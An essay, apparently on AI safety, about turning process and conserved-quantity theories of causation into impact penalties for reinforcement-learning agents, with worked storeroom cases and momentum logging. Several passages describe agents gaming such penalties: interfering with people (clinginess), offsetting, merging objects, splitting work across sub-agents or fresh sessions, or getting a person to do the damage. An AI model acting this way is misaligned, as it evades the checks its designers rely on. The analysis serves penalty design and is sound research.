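# Turning process and conserved-quantity theories of causation into penalties for reinforcement-learning agents

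## What causal production is and what an impact penalty needs

In a process theory of causation, a cause brings about its effect through a continuous process that connects them, such as a stone moving through the air, a radio signal or a current in a wire. The best-known versions, by the philosophers Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, are based on conserved quantities, whose totals stay constant in a closed system, such as energy, momentum and electric charge. Designers subtract an impact penalty from a reinforcement-learning agent's reward to discourage the agent from changing the world more than its task requires. Whether a process theory can provide such a penalty depends on whether what the agent transmits to the things around it can serve as a measure of how much it has affected them.

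### Rewards, penalties and baselines

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. At each time step t, the program, called an agent, receives a description of the state of its environment, s_t, and picks an action, a_t. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward r_t. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time. Training does not take into account anything the designer left out of the reward. For example, if a robot earns a point for each parcel it carries across a room and loses none for breaking a glass on a table in its way, training gives it no reason to go around the table.

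Nobody can list every glass in advance, so researchers have proposed a general charge. The agent receives r_t − λI_t in place of r_t, where I_t is some measure of the agent's impact and λ sets how much that measure weighs against the task. All the difficulty sits in I_t, and the familiar designs fill it with a comparison between what happened and a baseline, an alternative course of events:

- With an *inaction baseline*, the designer charges for the distance between the actual state and the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing.
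- *Relative reachability* is a charge for making other states harder to reach than they would have been from the baseline.
- *Attainable utility preservation* is a charge for any change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing.

Each of these needs a course of events that did not occur, which the agent has to get from a model or a simulator. The comparison can also give odd results. Suppose the robot's arm sweeps the glass off the table half a second before a cat, already in mid-leap, would have done the same. Shortly afterwards, the glass is broken in both the actual state and the inaction baseline, so a penalty on the difference between them falls to almost nothing, even though most people would say that the robot broke the glass.

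### Production and dependence

The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, explains cases like this one by arguing that the word "cause" covers two relations. An event *depends* on an earlier one if it would not have occurred without it. An event *produces* a later one if it helps to generate it or bring it about. This second definition is looser, and Hall relies on examples to clarify it. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a split second before Billy's arrives. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, but the shattering does not depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway.

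Hall uses a variant he owes to Steve Yablo to answer a reply that a defender of dependence might make, which is that without Suzy the bottle would have broken slightly later or into different pieces. In the variant, Billy throws a Smart Rock, which has a computer, sensors and a propulsion system, and is programmed to make sure that the bottle shatters exactly when and how it actually does. Suzy's throw already does this, so the Smart Rock never intervenes. Her rock still breaks the bottle, even though no detail of the shattering depends on her.

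Hall ties production to three theses:

- *Locality*: a sequence of intermediate causes, without gaps in space or time, connects a cause to its effect.
- *Intrinsicness*: take an event together with all its causes back to some earlier moment. In any duplicate of that structure under the same laws, the duplicates of those causes also cause the duplicate of the event, whatever else is going on nearby.
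- *Transitivity*: if c is a cause of d, and d of e, then c is a cause of e.

Dependence violates all three. Suppose a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy who would have gone on to stop a bomber hundreds of miles away. The bombing depends on his shot, though no chain of events connects the two, a pattern philosophers call double prevention. Dependence also conflicts with transitivity. Suppose Billy runs to stop Suzy from breaking a window, but trips over a root, and the window breaks. The breaking depends on the trip, and the trip depends on his having set out, so by transitivity his setting out helped to break the window. Hall finds that conclusion silly and takes it as evidence that dependence and transitivity belong to different concepts.

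Intrinsicness is the most useful thesis for designing a penalty. If it holds, whether the robot broke the glass depends only on what happens in the stretch of space and time between the robot's arm and the glass, and the cat is irrelevant. In *Metaphysics of Causation*, a survey of current theories, Max Kistler (2025) agrees that accounts based on transmission fit locality and intrinsicness, unlike accounts based on probabilities, counterfactuals or causal models. But he worries that laws of nature may ground transmission, in which case some of the locality could be lost. This matters little to an engineer whose simulator has its laws written into the code.

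Hall also offers an analysis of production, though he is less confident in it than in the distinction itself. A set of events at one moment is sufficient for a later event if the laws guarantee the later event when the set occurs and nothing else does. It is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Where exactly one minimally sufficient set exists at every moment leading up to the effect, and the sets at different moments fit together, Hall takes their members to be the producers. The bottle's shattering has two such sets, since either throw would have been enough, so he looks for a simpler scene that matches part of the actual one. If Suzy throws and Billy is absent, the whole flight of her rock matches what actually happened. Billy's throw has no such match, because any scene in which his rock breaks the bottle includes the rock hitting it, which did not actually happen.

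This recovers the right answer, but Hall's test depends on what would follow if only certain events occurred. To run it in a simulator, a designer would again have to generate sequences of events that never happened, whereas the process theorists tried to find production in the actual events alone.

### Marks and moving spots

Process theories of causation started from the path of a thing through space and time. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described "causal lines", series of events in which one can infer something about some members from others without knowing anything about the surroundings. But in some of these series, earlier events don't cause later ones. Hans Reichenbach's example is a rotating projector that throws a spot of light on a distant wall. The spot moves smoothly and keeps its shape, so its next position is easy to predict. Yet nothing passes from one position to the next, because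 the light at each position comes separately from the projector. If the wall is far enough away, the spot can even move faster than light, which no causal influence can do. Salmon called such things pseudo-processes, and shadows are another example.

His first test for telling them apart, from 1984, was whether a process can transmit a mark, meaning a local change in its structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* gives the principle in full. It applies to a process that would keep some characteristic Q from point A to point B if nothing interacted with it. If a single local interaction at A changes Q into Q*, the process transmits the mark to B if it shows Q* at B and at every stage in between, with no further interaction to maintain the change. A scratched stone passes the test because it stays scratched as it flies. The spot of light fails because a red filter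 held in the beam close to the wall turns the spot red only at that place, and the spot is white again once it has moved past the filter.

Critics argued that the principle was both too strict and too loose. Real processes almost always involve interactions. A sound wave exists only in a medium, and a field pulls on a falling body throughout its fall, so on a strict reading the principle excludes much ordinary causation. But if the ban on further interactions is relaxed, the spot counts as a causal process when someone runs along the wall with the filter to keep it red. Philip Kitcher pointed out that shadows can also acquire marks indirectly. If a passenger sticks a flag out of a car window, the car's shadow on the wall has a flag from then on. It was also unclear which characteristics count as marks. At some moment in the day, the shadow of the Sydney Opera House stops being nearer to the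 Harbour Bridge than to the Opera House. It keeps this new characteristic afterwards, which on a loose reading makes it a marked process.

Salmon eventually gave up his mark theory because it relied on counterfactuals (Phyllis Illari, *Why Theories of Causality Need Production*, 2010). Most causal processes never receive a mark. They qualified as causal because they *would* transmit one if somebody introduced it. An impact penalty built on marks would therefore also refer to something that did not happen, which production was supposed to avoid.

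### Conserved quantities

Aronson (1971) and Fair (1979) explained causation as the transfer of energy and momentum from cause to effect. According to Billy Wheeler's *How to Find Productive Causes in Big Data* (2018), both required the very same energy to survive the exchange. Dowe doubted that physical quantities keep their identity in this way. Wheeler illustrates the doubt with two people pushing a car uphill together. Each contributes a certain amount to the car's momentum, but nobody can point to the part that came from either person. A penalty can be calculated from the amounts alone, so Dowe's objection does not affect it.

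Dowe's own theory, which he first worked out in 1992 from a brief suggestion by Brian Skyrms, generalises from energy and momentum to any conserved quantity. He defines a causal process as the "world line of an object which possesses a conserved quantity", where a world line is the object's path through space and time. A causal interaction is an "intersection of world lines which involves exchange of a conserved ...". "Object" includes chairs, waves, people and even shadows, and "possesses" means only that science attributes the quantity to the object. An exchange occurs when the quantity changes in at least one process going into the intersection and at least one coming out, in accordance with the conservation law.

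We can apply this account to the broken glass without considering what would have happened otherwise. The arm and the glass both have mass and momentum, their paths meet, and momentum passes between them, so the meeting is a causal interaction. The cat is also a causal process, but it reaches the tabletop after the glass has left and exchanges nothing with it. The arm's shadow, which crossed the glass a moment earlier, counts as an object and has a shape and a speed, but it has no energy or momentum to transfer.

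Salmon adopted the idea with a stricter condition, that an object must *transmit* a conserved quantity. An object does so between A and B only if it has a fixed amount of the quantity at A, at B and at every stage between, with no interaction along the way that exchanges that quantity. He made the condition stricter because of the spot of light, which might be said to possess energy all along its path, since the lit patch of wall has energy at each instant. Salmon argues that the spot transmits nothing, because a constant string of interactions supplies that energy afresh. Dowe, who distrusts the sense of direction built into "transmission", argues that the energy belongs to the successive patches of plaster, which do not move.

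Philosophers also dispute what counts as an object. Christopher Hitchcock imagined a shadow that crosses an electrically charged plate. The region it covers always has the same charge, though no interaction keeps it so. Salmon and Dowe both reply that the plate has the charge and the shadow only moves over it. But the series of plate segments in shadow could also be treated as one moving thing. Dowe denies that such a patchwork, made of different material at different times, is an object. Salmon adds a rule that where two processes overlap, the amount of the quantity in the overlap must be the sum of what each brings, and the charge on the plate does not rise as the shadow passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further counterexample to Salmon's version from Sungho Choi, so the dispute is not settled. It also matters in practice, because a simulator's designer decides which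 numbers together make up one object, and a careless choice would make the simulator register transfers that never happened.

The notion of a conserved quantity has its own problems. Hitchcock objected that the definition of causation is circular if "closed system" means a system with no causal interactions with the outside. To fix this, Choi defines closure through rates of change of the quantity inside and outside the system, without mentioning causes. John Norton's warning seems to me more important for anyone who writes software.

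Norton cautions that if theorists choose their conserved quantities too freely, they can devise an artificial one that makes any process they like count as causal. This is easy to do by accident in a simulated world, where the programmer can quickly define a new invariant.

### Information as the thing transmitted

Physics lets us measure the size of an agent's transfers, but that size often doesn't match their impact. Sending an e-mail moves a little charge through some wires, and the amount is about the same whether the e-mail orders lunch or dismisses the staff. Kistler discusses a similar objection, that when Mary asks Peter to stand up and he does, what matters is that he understood her, not the energy in the sound.

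Illari calls this the problem of applicability. Smoking causes cancer, but cancer research does not deal with charge, mass or momentum. She wants an account of production that covers such cases because researchers use production to rule possible causes in or out, by asking whether a link could exist. Nothing can influence an event from so far away that light could not have reached it in time. If a reaction needs more energy than the cell has available, a biochemist must drop the proposed pathway or find another energy source. Such constraints cannot be applied to statements about dependence, because these connect a cause and an effect that may be far apart without describing the link between them.

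Her proposal builds on John Collier's view that causation is the transfer of a particular token of information from one state of a system to another. Collier defines the information in a thing without reference to any mind. The answers to a standard set of yes-or-no questions that together single out the thing form a string of ones and zeros, and the amount of information is the length of that string once it is compressed as far as possible. Information travels through channels. The switch, battery, case and bulb of a flashlight form a channel, because one can infer something about the state of the bulb from the state of the switch by way of the parts between them. Two states are causally connected if a channel between them preserves some of the information in the earlier state. The account easily covers Salmon's example of a remote control that opens a garage door, where information passes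 from the button to the signal to the motor.

Illari adds that each science can discover which channels exist in its domain and what limits they obey. She identifies these channels with the mechanisms scientists already describe. Collier claims that, within physics, the conserved-quantity theory follows from his own. If Illari and Collier are right, the same concept covers the arm that hits the glass and the e-mail that dismisses the staff.

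Collier's account must, however, exclude cases like two bulbs on one switch, where each bulb's state can be inferred perfectly from the other's but nothing passes between them. It relies on the requirement that the *same token* of information be present at each stage, and Wheeler asks how anyone would establish that in practice. He judges the account too abstract for working scientists as it stands, and proposes requiring equal amounts of information instead of identical information, which calls for a numerical measure. Even with such a measure, information is awkward to treat as something transferred, because a file copied to a second disk is still on the first, whereas a ball loses the momentum it transfers.

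### Why a designer might want production

A production-based penalty is an impact penalty computed from what the agent's actions transmit to things in the actual run. The designer needs a record of contacts, transfers or messages, but does not need to know what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A robot that breaks a glass is therefore penalized even if a cat would have broken it anyway.

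A production-based penalty also avoids penalizing the agent for things it never touched. Suppose the inaction baseline comes from a simulator with some randomness, and a gust of wind topples a plant in the real run but not in the simulated one. A penalty on the difference between the two states would count the fallen plant against the agent. A production-based penalty would not, because no process connects the agent to the plant. The agent still has to predict each action's penalty while it learns or plans, but the actual events determine what that penalty is.

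A production-based impact penalty is coherent even if, as Hall holds, rational choice is guided by dependence rather than production. Hall's example is a player who cares only about the team's victory, when the team will certainly win if the player stays on the bench and will probably lose otherwise. The player should stay on the bench, even though only by playing could they help to produce a win. But Hall allows that production can matter to a decision when the outcomes the agent values are themselves partly a matter of who produced what. An impact penalty fits this exception. The agent still chooses by dependence, since it considers how its total reward depends on its action, but the reward treats "the glass broke" and "the glass broke by my doing" as different outcomes with different penalties. Whether these are the right penalties is less clear, since the agent may not be penalized for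 harm that it merely permits, or lets through by removing a barrier.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* follows James Woodward in separating the question of what makes causal claims true from the questions of how people reason about causes and what causal concepts are useful for. Dowe's analysis addresses the first question. He calls it empirical, meaning that it is a hypothesis about what causation is in our world, to be judged against physics, and need not cover the spells in fairy tales. Dowe did not intend it as a measuring procedure, and it contains no rule for which exchanges to add up, over what period or in what units. Photons pass between almost any two events that are close enough together, as Kistler notes, so a robot that stands still in a lit room is already interacting, in Dowe's sense, with the walls, the table and the glass.

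## Specifying the penalty: objects, boundary and quantity

In the conserved-quantity theory, a causal interaction occurs when two things meet and exchange a conserved quantity such as momentum. A designer who wants to penalize an agent for such interactions must also decide which things count, what belongs to the agent itself, which quantity to add up, and how large the penalty per unit should be. Five incidents in an imaginary storeroom show why these decisions matter.

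- *Case A.* A robot gives a 2 kg cart a speed of 1 m/s, and the cart strikes a 0.5 kg vase.
- *Case B.* The robot presses a button, which takes 0.002 joules of energy, and a mains-powered press delivers 500 joules to whatever lies under it.
- *Case C.* The robot lifts a barrier out of the way of a cart that is already rolling toward the vase.
- *Case D.* The robot stands by while such a cart hits the vase.
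- *Case E.* A software agent edits one line of a configuration file, and a nightly job copies the line to 1,000 machines.

Case A is easy because the robot starts a chain of two contacts. In case B, nearly all the energy comes from the mains. In cases C and D, the robot passes nothing to the cart or the vase, and in case E, the energy involved has little to do with the size of the effect.

### From world lines to state factors

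A program can register an exchange between two things only if it stores them separately. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, use a standard format that stores things this way, the factored Markov decision process. It describes the state as a list of features, called state factors, such as the agent's location, whether each door is open, how clean each carpet is and where each box stands. An action usually changes only a few factors. Toggling a switch, for example, leaves the boxes, doors and carpets as they were. Once the storeroom is described in this format, each clause of the theory can be translated into it.

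| Conserved-quantity theory | Factored environment | Case A |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A state factor, or a fixed group of factors | The cart, with its mass, position and velocity |
| World line | The factor's values at every step of the run | The cart's recorded positions and velocities |
| Possession of a conserved quantity | A function that gives the factor an amount at each step | Mass times velocity |
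| Intersection of world lines | A shared time step in which two factors meet | The step in which the cart reaches the vase |
| Exchange | A matched change: one factor loses what the other gains | The cart slows down and the vase starts to move |

The entry for intersections fits least closely. World lines intersect where they share both a place and a time, but all the factors in a simulator share every time step, so the designer also needs a test for contact. The physics engine already runs one for solid bodies. Files and bank accounts have no location in the relevant sense, and the nearest equivalent is an operation that reads from one file or account and writes to another.

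The program must also log each contact, because comparing states can miss exchanges. For example, if the cart presses the vase against a wall, the vase may gain a unit of momentum from the cart and lose a unit to the wall within one step, so its velocity is zero before and after.

The table follows Dowe's version of the theory because Salmon's requires the amount of a conserved quantity to stay fixed between interactions, which is too strict for a storeroom. A cart rolling along an aisle continuously loses momentum to friction, so by Salmon's definition it doesn't transmit momentum, and the causal connection from the robot to the vase would be lost.

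### The general form

At each step t the agent receives

r_t − λ Σ_i w_i m_i(t)

where m_i(t) is the amount of the chosen quantity that reached object i from the agent during that step, directly or by way of other objects. The weight w_i sets how much a unit matters when it reaches that object, and λ scales the whole penalty. Over a run, the agent loses λ times the sum, over all steps and objects, of weight times amount. In case A the robot's momentum counts when it reaches the cart, and part of it counts again when it reaches the vase. If a second robot had also pushed the cart, the designer would need a further rule for dividing the vase's momentum between them, for instance in proportion to the two pushes.

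The formula has the same shape as the r_t − λI_t of earlier designs. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) uses U = u − μR. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a multiple of the actual state's deviation from a baseline state. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) finds that most proposals fit this pattern. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this pattern by generalising attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and replacing the fixed λ with one that the system adjusts as it runs. In the production-based version, the amounts m_i(t) replace both the baseline and the measure of deviation from it.

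These amounts are magnitudes, so they are never negative. If a push to the left could cancel a push to the right, the robot could shove the cart away, stop it and incur no penalty. The penalty therefore measures the agent's contribution, which can differ from the outcome. In *Causation and Misconnections*, Dowe (2004) discusses a case in which John turns on a heater, Jane opens a window, and the room ends up colder than before. Dowe accepts that the heater is a partial cause of the room's final temperature of, say, 4°C. The formula would likewise penalize John for the heat he added.

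Dowe's other example in the same paper bears on the worry that a robot in a lit room is always interacting with the walls. A photographer's flash goes off just as the white billiard ball strikes the black one. If the light alters the balls' momentum at all, Dowe counts the flash as a cause of the black ball's sinking, because he includes every contribution, however small. On this view, a penalty that was the same for every causal interaction would be useless, since the robot would keep incurring it by reflecting light. But the formula multiplies by the amount, so reflected light adds almost nothing to the sum.

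Because the sum is linear, the robot can't reduce its penalty by dividing one push into ten. If the designer squared each amount to penalize large transfers more heavily, ten pushes, each a tenth as strong, would incur a total of 10 × 0.01, a tenth of the penalty for the single push. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) solves this problem for a scheme that insures the actions of AI agents one at a time. The scheme keeps a running total E of the agent's exposure to loss and charges Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E) for an action that adds ΔE, where Φ is a function that never decreases. When the charges are summed, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on where E started and ended. A designer who wants the second joule to carry a larger penalty than the first can apply the same method to a running total for each object.

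### Which things are objects

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost any collection of matter can count as an object in the conserved-quantity theory, provided it is not made up of different things at different times. This is acceptable to a philosopher who only asks whether a process is causal, but a designer who adds up amounts can get different totals depending on how matter is divided into objects. Suppose the robot stands between two 2 kg carts and pushes them apart, each at 1 m/s. If each cart is an object, the robot has transmitted 2 + 2 = 4 kg·m/s. If the designer has entered "the carts" as one object, their opposite momenta cancel, and the penalty is zero even though the robot has set both carts rolling.

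A merged object also hides what happens inside it. If the cart and the vase in case A form a single factor, the program records the robot's push but misses the collision, because the momentum that passes from cart to vase never leaves the factor. Splitting an object can instead add its internal motion to the score. A wheel spinning in place has no net momentum, but each piece of its rim has a lot, so a designer who lists the pieces separately will get a high score.

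When a description refers to different things at different times, treating them as one object produces false transfers. Sungho Choi's counterexample to Salmon's theory is a plate with twice as much electric charge per unit of area on one side of a line as on the other. If whatever part of the plate lies in shadow counts as one moving object, its charge doubles when the shadow crosses to the more densely charged side. That qualifies as a causal interaction under the theory, even though nothing has happened to the plate. A programmer can make the same mistake with a factor called "selected account". When an agent clicks from an account that holds $100 to one that holds $5,000, the factor's value rises by $4,900. Requiring a matching change elsewhere exposes the error, since no other account has lost that sum.

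Lindner and colleagues add that a capable system may predict better if it revises its own features, in which case the designer no longer decides how fine-grained they are. An agent that could redraw its objects to lower its penalty would have a reason to merge the two carts, so the list of objects has to stay outside anything that training can alter.

Krakovna and colleagues object to predefined features because they require a lot of human input and suit only narrow environments. This objection is weaker for a simulator, whose code already lists every body, than for a robot that has to identify objects in a camera image. Armstrong and Levinstein instead imagine a list of millions or billions of variables, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, hoping that no agent could gain great power without disturbing some of them. Their penalty compares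 the probabilities of these values with the AI switched on and switched off, so it can use any measurable variable. A production-based list can include only things that can receive the quantity, which excludes closing prices.

The list should also cover the property of people who have no part in the task. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that could grant favours at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on favours that hurt that team cut the share of harmful outcomes among trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the overall rate of favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for them fell by seven points too. This penalty applied to harm itself, which somebody had to define. A production-based penalty would count every transfer to the absent team's files, harmful or not, and might well suppress more useful cooperation.

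### Where the agent ends

The penalty has to exempt something on the agent's side, or the robot would be penalized for every movement of its own arm. Zhang and colleagues treat the agent's location as freely changeable for the same reason. Armstrong and Levinstein leave the AI's own electricity consumption off their list, although they would allow the whole county's consumption on it if the AI's share were too small to distinguish from the noise.

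Chen divides the state into an internal part and an external part, which contains only what a contract names, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, security permissions and production systems. The agent's reasoning and intermediate text incur no toll, but a payment, a database write or a sent e-mail can. Chen's toll is based on dependence, since it compares the risk of each action with that of a safe default, such as saving the e-mail as a draft. A production-based penalty can use the same division of the state and count the amounts that cross from the internal part to the external one.

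Tools make the boundary harder to draw. If the robot sweeps with a broom, it makes sense to put the broom inside the boundary and count only what the broom passes on. The press in case B is harder to place, because the robot's contribution is 0.002 joules if the press is outside the boundary and 500 joules if it is inside. A sub-agent, a second program to which the first hands part of its work, raises the same problem. If the sub-agent is outside, the first agent is penalized for one short message and not for the work the sub-agent then does. Chen's proof that splitting an action doesn't reduce the penalty holds only within one boundary, and Chen lists proxy agents and fresh sessions among the ways around it. The proposed remedy is to aggregate everything under common control.

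In the storeroom, Chen's remedy would put the press inside the boundary for as long as the robot's button controls it. The philosophical drawback is that this relies on a claim about dependence, because saying that the robot controls the press amounts to saying that the press would have stayed up if the robot had not pressed the button. The designer makes that judgement once, in advance, so the program still doesn't have to simulate an alternative course of events at each step. But the designer has to know what each tool can do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites recent work arguing that a tool's interface should include information about its effects. If the press's interface listed "up to 500 joules, from the mains", the designer would have the figure needed.

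### Which quantity, and who sets the weights

Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for its production rate and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. Several reactions make the same product but release different waste, some of it harmless oxygen and some of it toxic. The penalty favors the reaction that releases the least waste by mass, even if most of that waste is toxic. Raising the penalty weight λ doesn't help, because the plant either stops or keeps releasing the toxic waste.

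Mass is conserved in any chemical reaction, to within the accuracy of a scale, so a production-based penalty on mass would fail in the same way. The problem is that it treats a kilogram of oxygen like a kilogram of poison. The designer can correct this by weighting either the substances or the things that receive them, such as a river or somebody's lungs. If the penalty mixes quantities, the weights must also convert units. Lindner and colleagues note that λ generally does this conversion, but a single λ cannot convert both joules and dollars into reward.

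The weights do not come from physics. People single out some causes and ignore others, but Dowe treats this habit as "pragmatics", which his theory does not cover. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, though their weights would apply to the states an agent can reach rather than to objects. Zhang and colleagues have the agent ask its user. They sort features into free (the agent may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown (it must treat them as locked until the user says otherwise). In the formula, a free feature has a weight of zero, and a locked one has a weight so high that no task reward can offset the penalty for changing it.

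People don't want to answer questions about every item in a building, so the algorithm first finds the features worth asking about. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a room, which it can reach by crossing a carpet or by going through doors and past boxes. There are seven unknown features: the carpet, three boxes and three doors. Only the carpet, two of the boxes and one of the doors matter, because no route the robot might prefer changes the others.

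The same filter would work for weights. A designer could give every object a default weight and ask people only about the objects that a good plan would disturb.

All of this brings value judgements back into a penalty that was meant to avoid them. Lindner and colleagues argue that the established measures face the same problem, since a penalty that ignores whether an effect is good or bad will also discourage good effects. An agent that found a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job would be penalised for every kilogram. Default weights still save some work, because they penalise the agent for disturbing even objects that nobody thought about.

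### Effects the task requires

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the size of the reward can separate breaking eggs to make an omelette, which is necessary, from breaking a vase to cross a room, which is not. With the right scale, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the agent saves by walking through the vase but not the large reward for the omelette. The task reward also has to be set with some care. Armstrong and Levinstein want it to have an upper limit that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that no huge gain can outweigh the penalty for a huge impact.

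A designer can also exempt the task's own objects. If the robot's job is to deliver the cart, the designer can set the cart's penalty weight to zero and leave the vase's unchanged, so the robot in case A is still penalized for the collision. But the robot could then push the cart at ten times the necessary speed without penalty. A stricter option is an allowance that exempts only the momentum transfer the task needs. On a level floor with little friction, the robot needs 2 kg·m/s to get the cart moving at 1 m/s and another 2 kg·m/s to stop it, so the designer could exempt the first 4 kg·m/s and penalize the rest. The designer has to estimate what the task needs, which is easy for one cart but much harder for a task like tidying the storeroom.

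The exemption should not cover everything that follows from the task. If everything the cart did after delivery were exempt, the robot could deliver it at the top of a ramp and incur no penalty when it rolled down and hit the vase.

### Clinginess

An agent penalized for every change in its surroundings has an incentive to stop people from changing anything. Researchers call this clinginess, or interference. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated it in a small grid world modelled on a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt.

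The experimenters trained agents with several penalties and scored them from 0, for taking the dish, to 1, for leaving it alone. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8. With relative reachability or attainable utility measured against the starting state, it scored 0. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach a state that contains it, and the agent could avoid that loss by keeping the customer from eating. With the same penalties measured against an inaction baseline, the scores were close to 1, because the customer also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing.

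A production-based penalty gives the same result without a baseline. It is roughly zero if the agent leaves the dish alone, and it penalizes the agent for the momentum and energy it transmits if it lifts the dish off the belt.

A penalty on momentum has an advantage over an inaction baseline when people react to the agent. Suppose the customer sees the robot, takes fright and leaves without eating. The customer would have eaten the sushi if the robot had stayed idle, so the actual state differs from the baseline. The inaction baseline therefore penalizes the robot for the customer's decision, which gives it a reason to keep customers in their seats. The momentum penalty counts only what the robot transmitted, and the light that reached the customer's eyes carries hardly any momentum. However, the robot could also ask a customer to smash the dish and be penalized only for the sound of its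 voice, which is a strong reason to measure information as well.

A production-based penalty also removes the incentive for the opposite behavior, offsetting. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt that would carry it to destruction. Under several penalties with an inaction baseline, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline and the agent is penalized for as long as the actual state differs from the baseline. A production-based penalty does not keep accumulating in this way, and putting the vase back would add a penalty for a second transfer.

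Some offsetting is useful, however. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example in which an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and wind will blow through the open front door and knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. A production-based penalty penalizes the agent for closing the door, because that takes energy, but leaving it open adds no penalty, because the wind supplies the momentum that topples the vase.

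## Measuring transfers of energy, momentum and money

The penalty formula requires a number m_i(t) for every object and time step, the amount of momentum, energy or money that reached the object from the agent. In a simulator of solid bodies, the physics engine, which computes how the bodies move, already calculates most of these numbers. It computes the force at each contact to keep bodies from passing through one another, so the designer only has to save the results.

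### Logging a collision

The impulse is the force multiplied by the time it acts, and it equals the momentum transferred through the contact. If the cart delivers an impulse J to the vase during one step, the vase gains momentum J and the cart loses the same amount. The contact also does work on each body, adding or removing energy. For a body that doesn't spin, the work is the impulse on it times the average of its velocities before and after the step. Spinning bodies need a similar entry for angular momentum. Each line of the log holds the time step, the two bodies, the impulse and the work done on each body.

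In case A, a 2 kg cart rolling at 1 m/s strikes a 0.5 kg vase at rest. If the collision is perfectly elastic, so that no kinetic energy turns into heat, the vase leaves at 1.6 m/s and the cart slows to 0.6 m/s. The cart gives the vase an impulse of 0.8 kg·m/s. The vase's average velocity during the collision is 0.8 m/s, so the work done on it is the impulse times this velocity, or 0.64 joules, which equals its final kinetic energy. The cart's kinetic energy falls from 1 joule to 0.36 joules.

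The log can also be checked against each body's change in momentum, which must equal the sum of the impulses from all contacts, gravity and the motors. If the two differ, the program has missed something.

Real vases rarely bounce like this. At the other extreme, the vase stays pressed against the cart and the two move off together.

| Collision | Speed of cart and vase afterwards | Momentum the vase gains | Kinetic energy the vase gains | Kinetic energy that disappears |
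|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly elastic | 0.6 and 1.6 m/s | 0.8 kg·m/s | 0.64 J | 0 |
| Vase stays against cart | both 0.8 m/s | 0.4 kg·m/s | 0.16 J | 0.2 J |

The 0.2 joules of kinetic energy lost in the second collision go into heat, sound and any cracking of the vase. A penalty on the kinetic energy the vase receives would therefore be four times as large for the harmless bounce as for the collision that might break the vase. The designer can fix this by logging the lost energy separately and weighting it more heavily.

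Lupher (2009) raises a different problem in *A physical critique of physical causation*, objecting that the conserved-quantity theory does not account for static causal interactions. If a robot hand squeezes the vase from both sides, the two impulses cancel, as they do when the cart presses the vase against a wall. A log of contacts still records both impulses, but it also gives a high score to harmless support. Holding the vase still against gravity takes 4.9 newtons, so after one second the robot has transferred 4.9 kg·m/s to the vase, about six times what the vase got from the cart in the elastic collision.

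Lupher also argues that some conserved quantities cannot be used to distinguish causal interactions. Electric charge would be useless in case A because neither the cart nor the vase gains or loses any. His remaining objection is that other conserved quantities cannot always be properties of fields or particles. A designer might run into this problem if the robot pushes one magnet toward another that repels it and holds it there. The robot has done work, but both magnets are at rest and neither has gained kinetic energy. Physicists attribute the energy to the magnetic field. The log can include the field as an extra object, but that does not establish a path for the energy from one place to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marc Lange has argued that electromagnetic field energy is not a kind of stuff that flows in a uniquely identifiable way between regions.

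Most storeroom robots use solid parts to push things, so the designer can often leave fields out. Squeezing is harder to leave out, because robots grip things so often.

### How much came from the robot

Suppose a person has already set the cart rolling at 1 m/s, and the robot speeds it up to 2 m/s before it hits the vase. The cart's momentum rises from 2 to 4 kg·m/s and its kinetic energy from 1 to 4 joules, so the robot supplied half of the momentum and three quarters of the energy. An elastic collision then gives the vase 2.56 joules. The robot is responsible for 1.92 joules if the designer divides this energy in proportion to the energy each pusher supplied, or 1.28 joules if the designer uses momentum instead.

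The energy share also depends on who pushes first. The person and the robot gave the cart equal impulses, but the robot pushed second and did three times as much work because the cart was already moving. If the robot had pushed first, its share would have been a quarter instead of three quarters. An agent penalized by its share of the energy could therefore lower its penalty by pushing first. Calculating the shares from momentum removes that incentive.

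Another drawback of energy is that the amount transferred depends on the frame of reference in which speeds are measured. Suppose the storeroom is a railway carriage travelling at 30 m/s, and the robot pushes the 2 kg cart forward from rest to 1 m/s relative to the carriage. The cart gains 1 joule measured from inside the carriage, but 61 joules measured from the track, where its speed rises from 30 to 31 m/s. It gains 2 kg·m/s of momentum in both frames.

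The robot's *share* of the momentum and energy, however, depends on the frame. To an observer moving with the person's cart at 1 m/s, the cart is at rest before the robot touches it, so the robot supplies all the cart's momentum and energy. The designer has to choose a frame and keep to it. The floor is the natural choice in a storeroom, since the vases stand on it.

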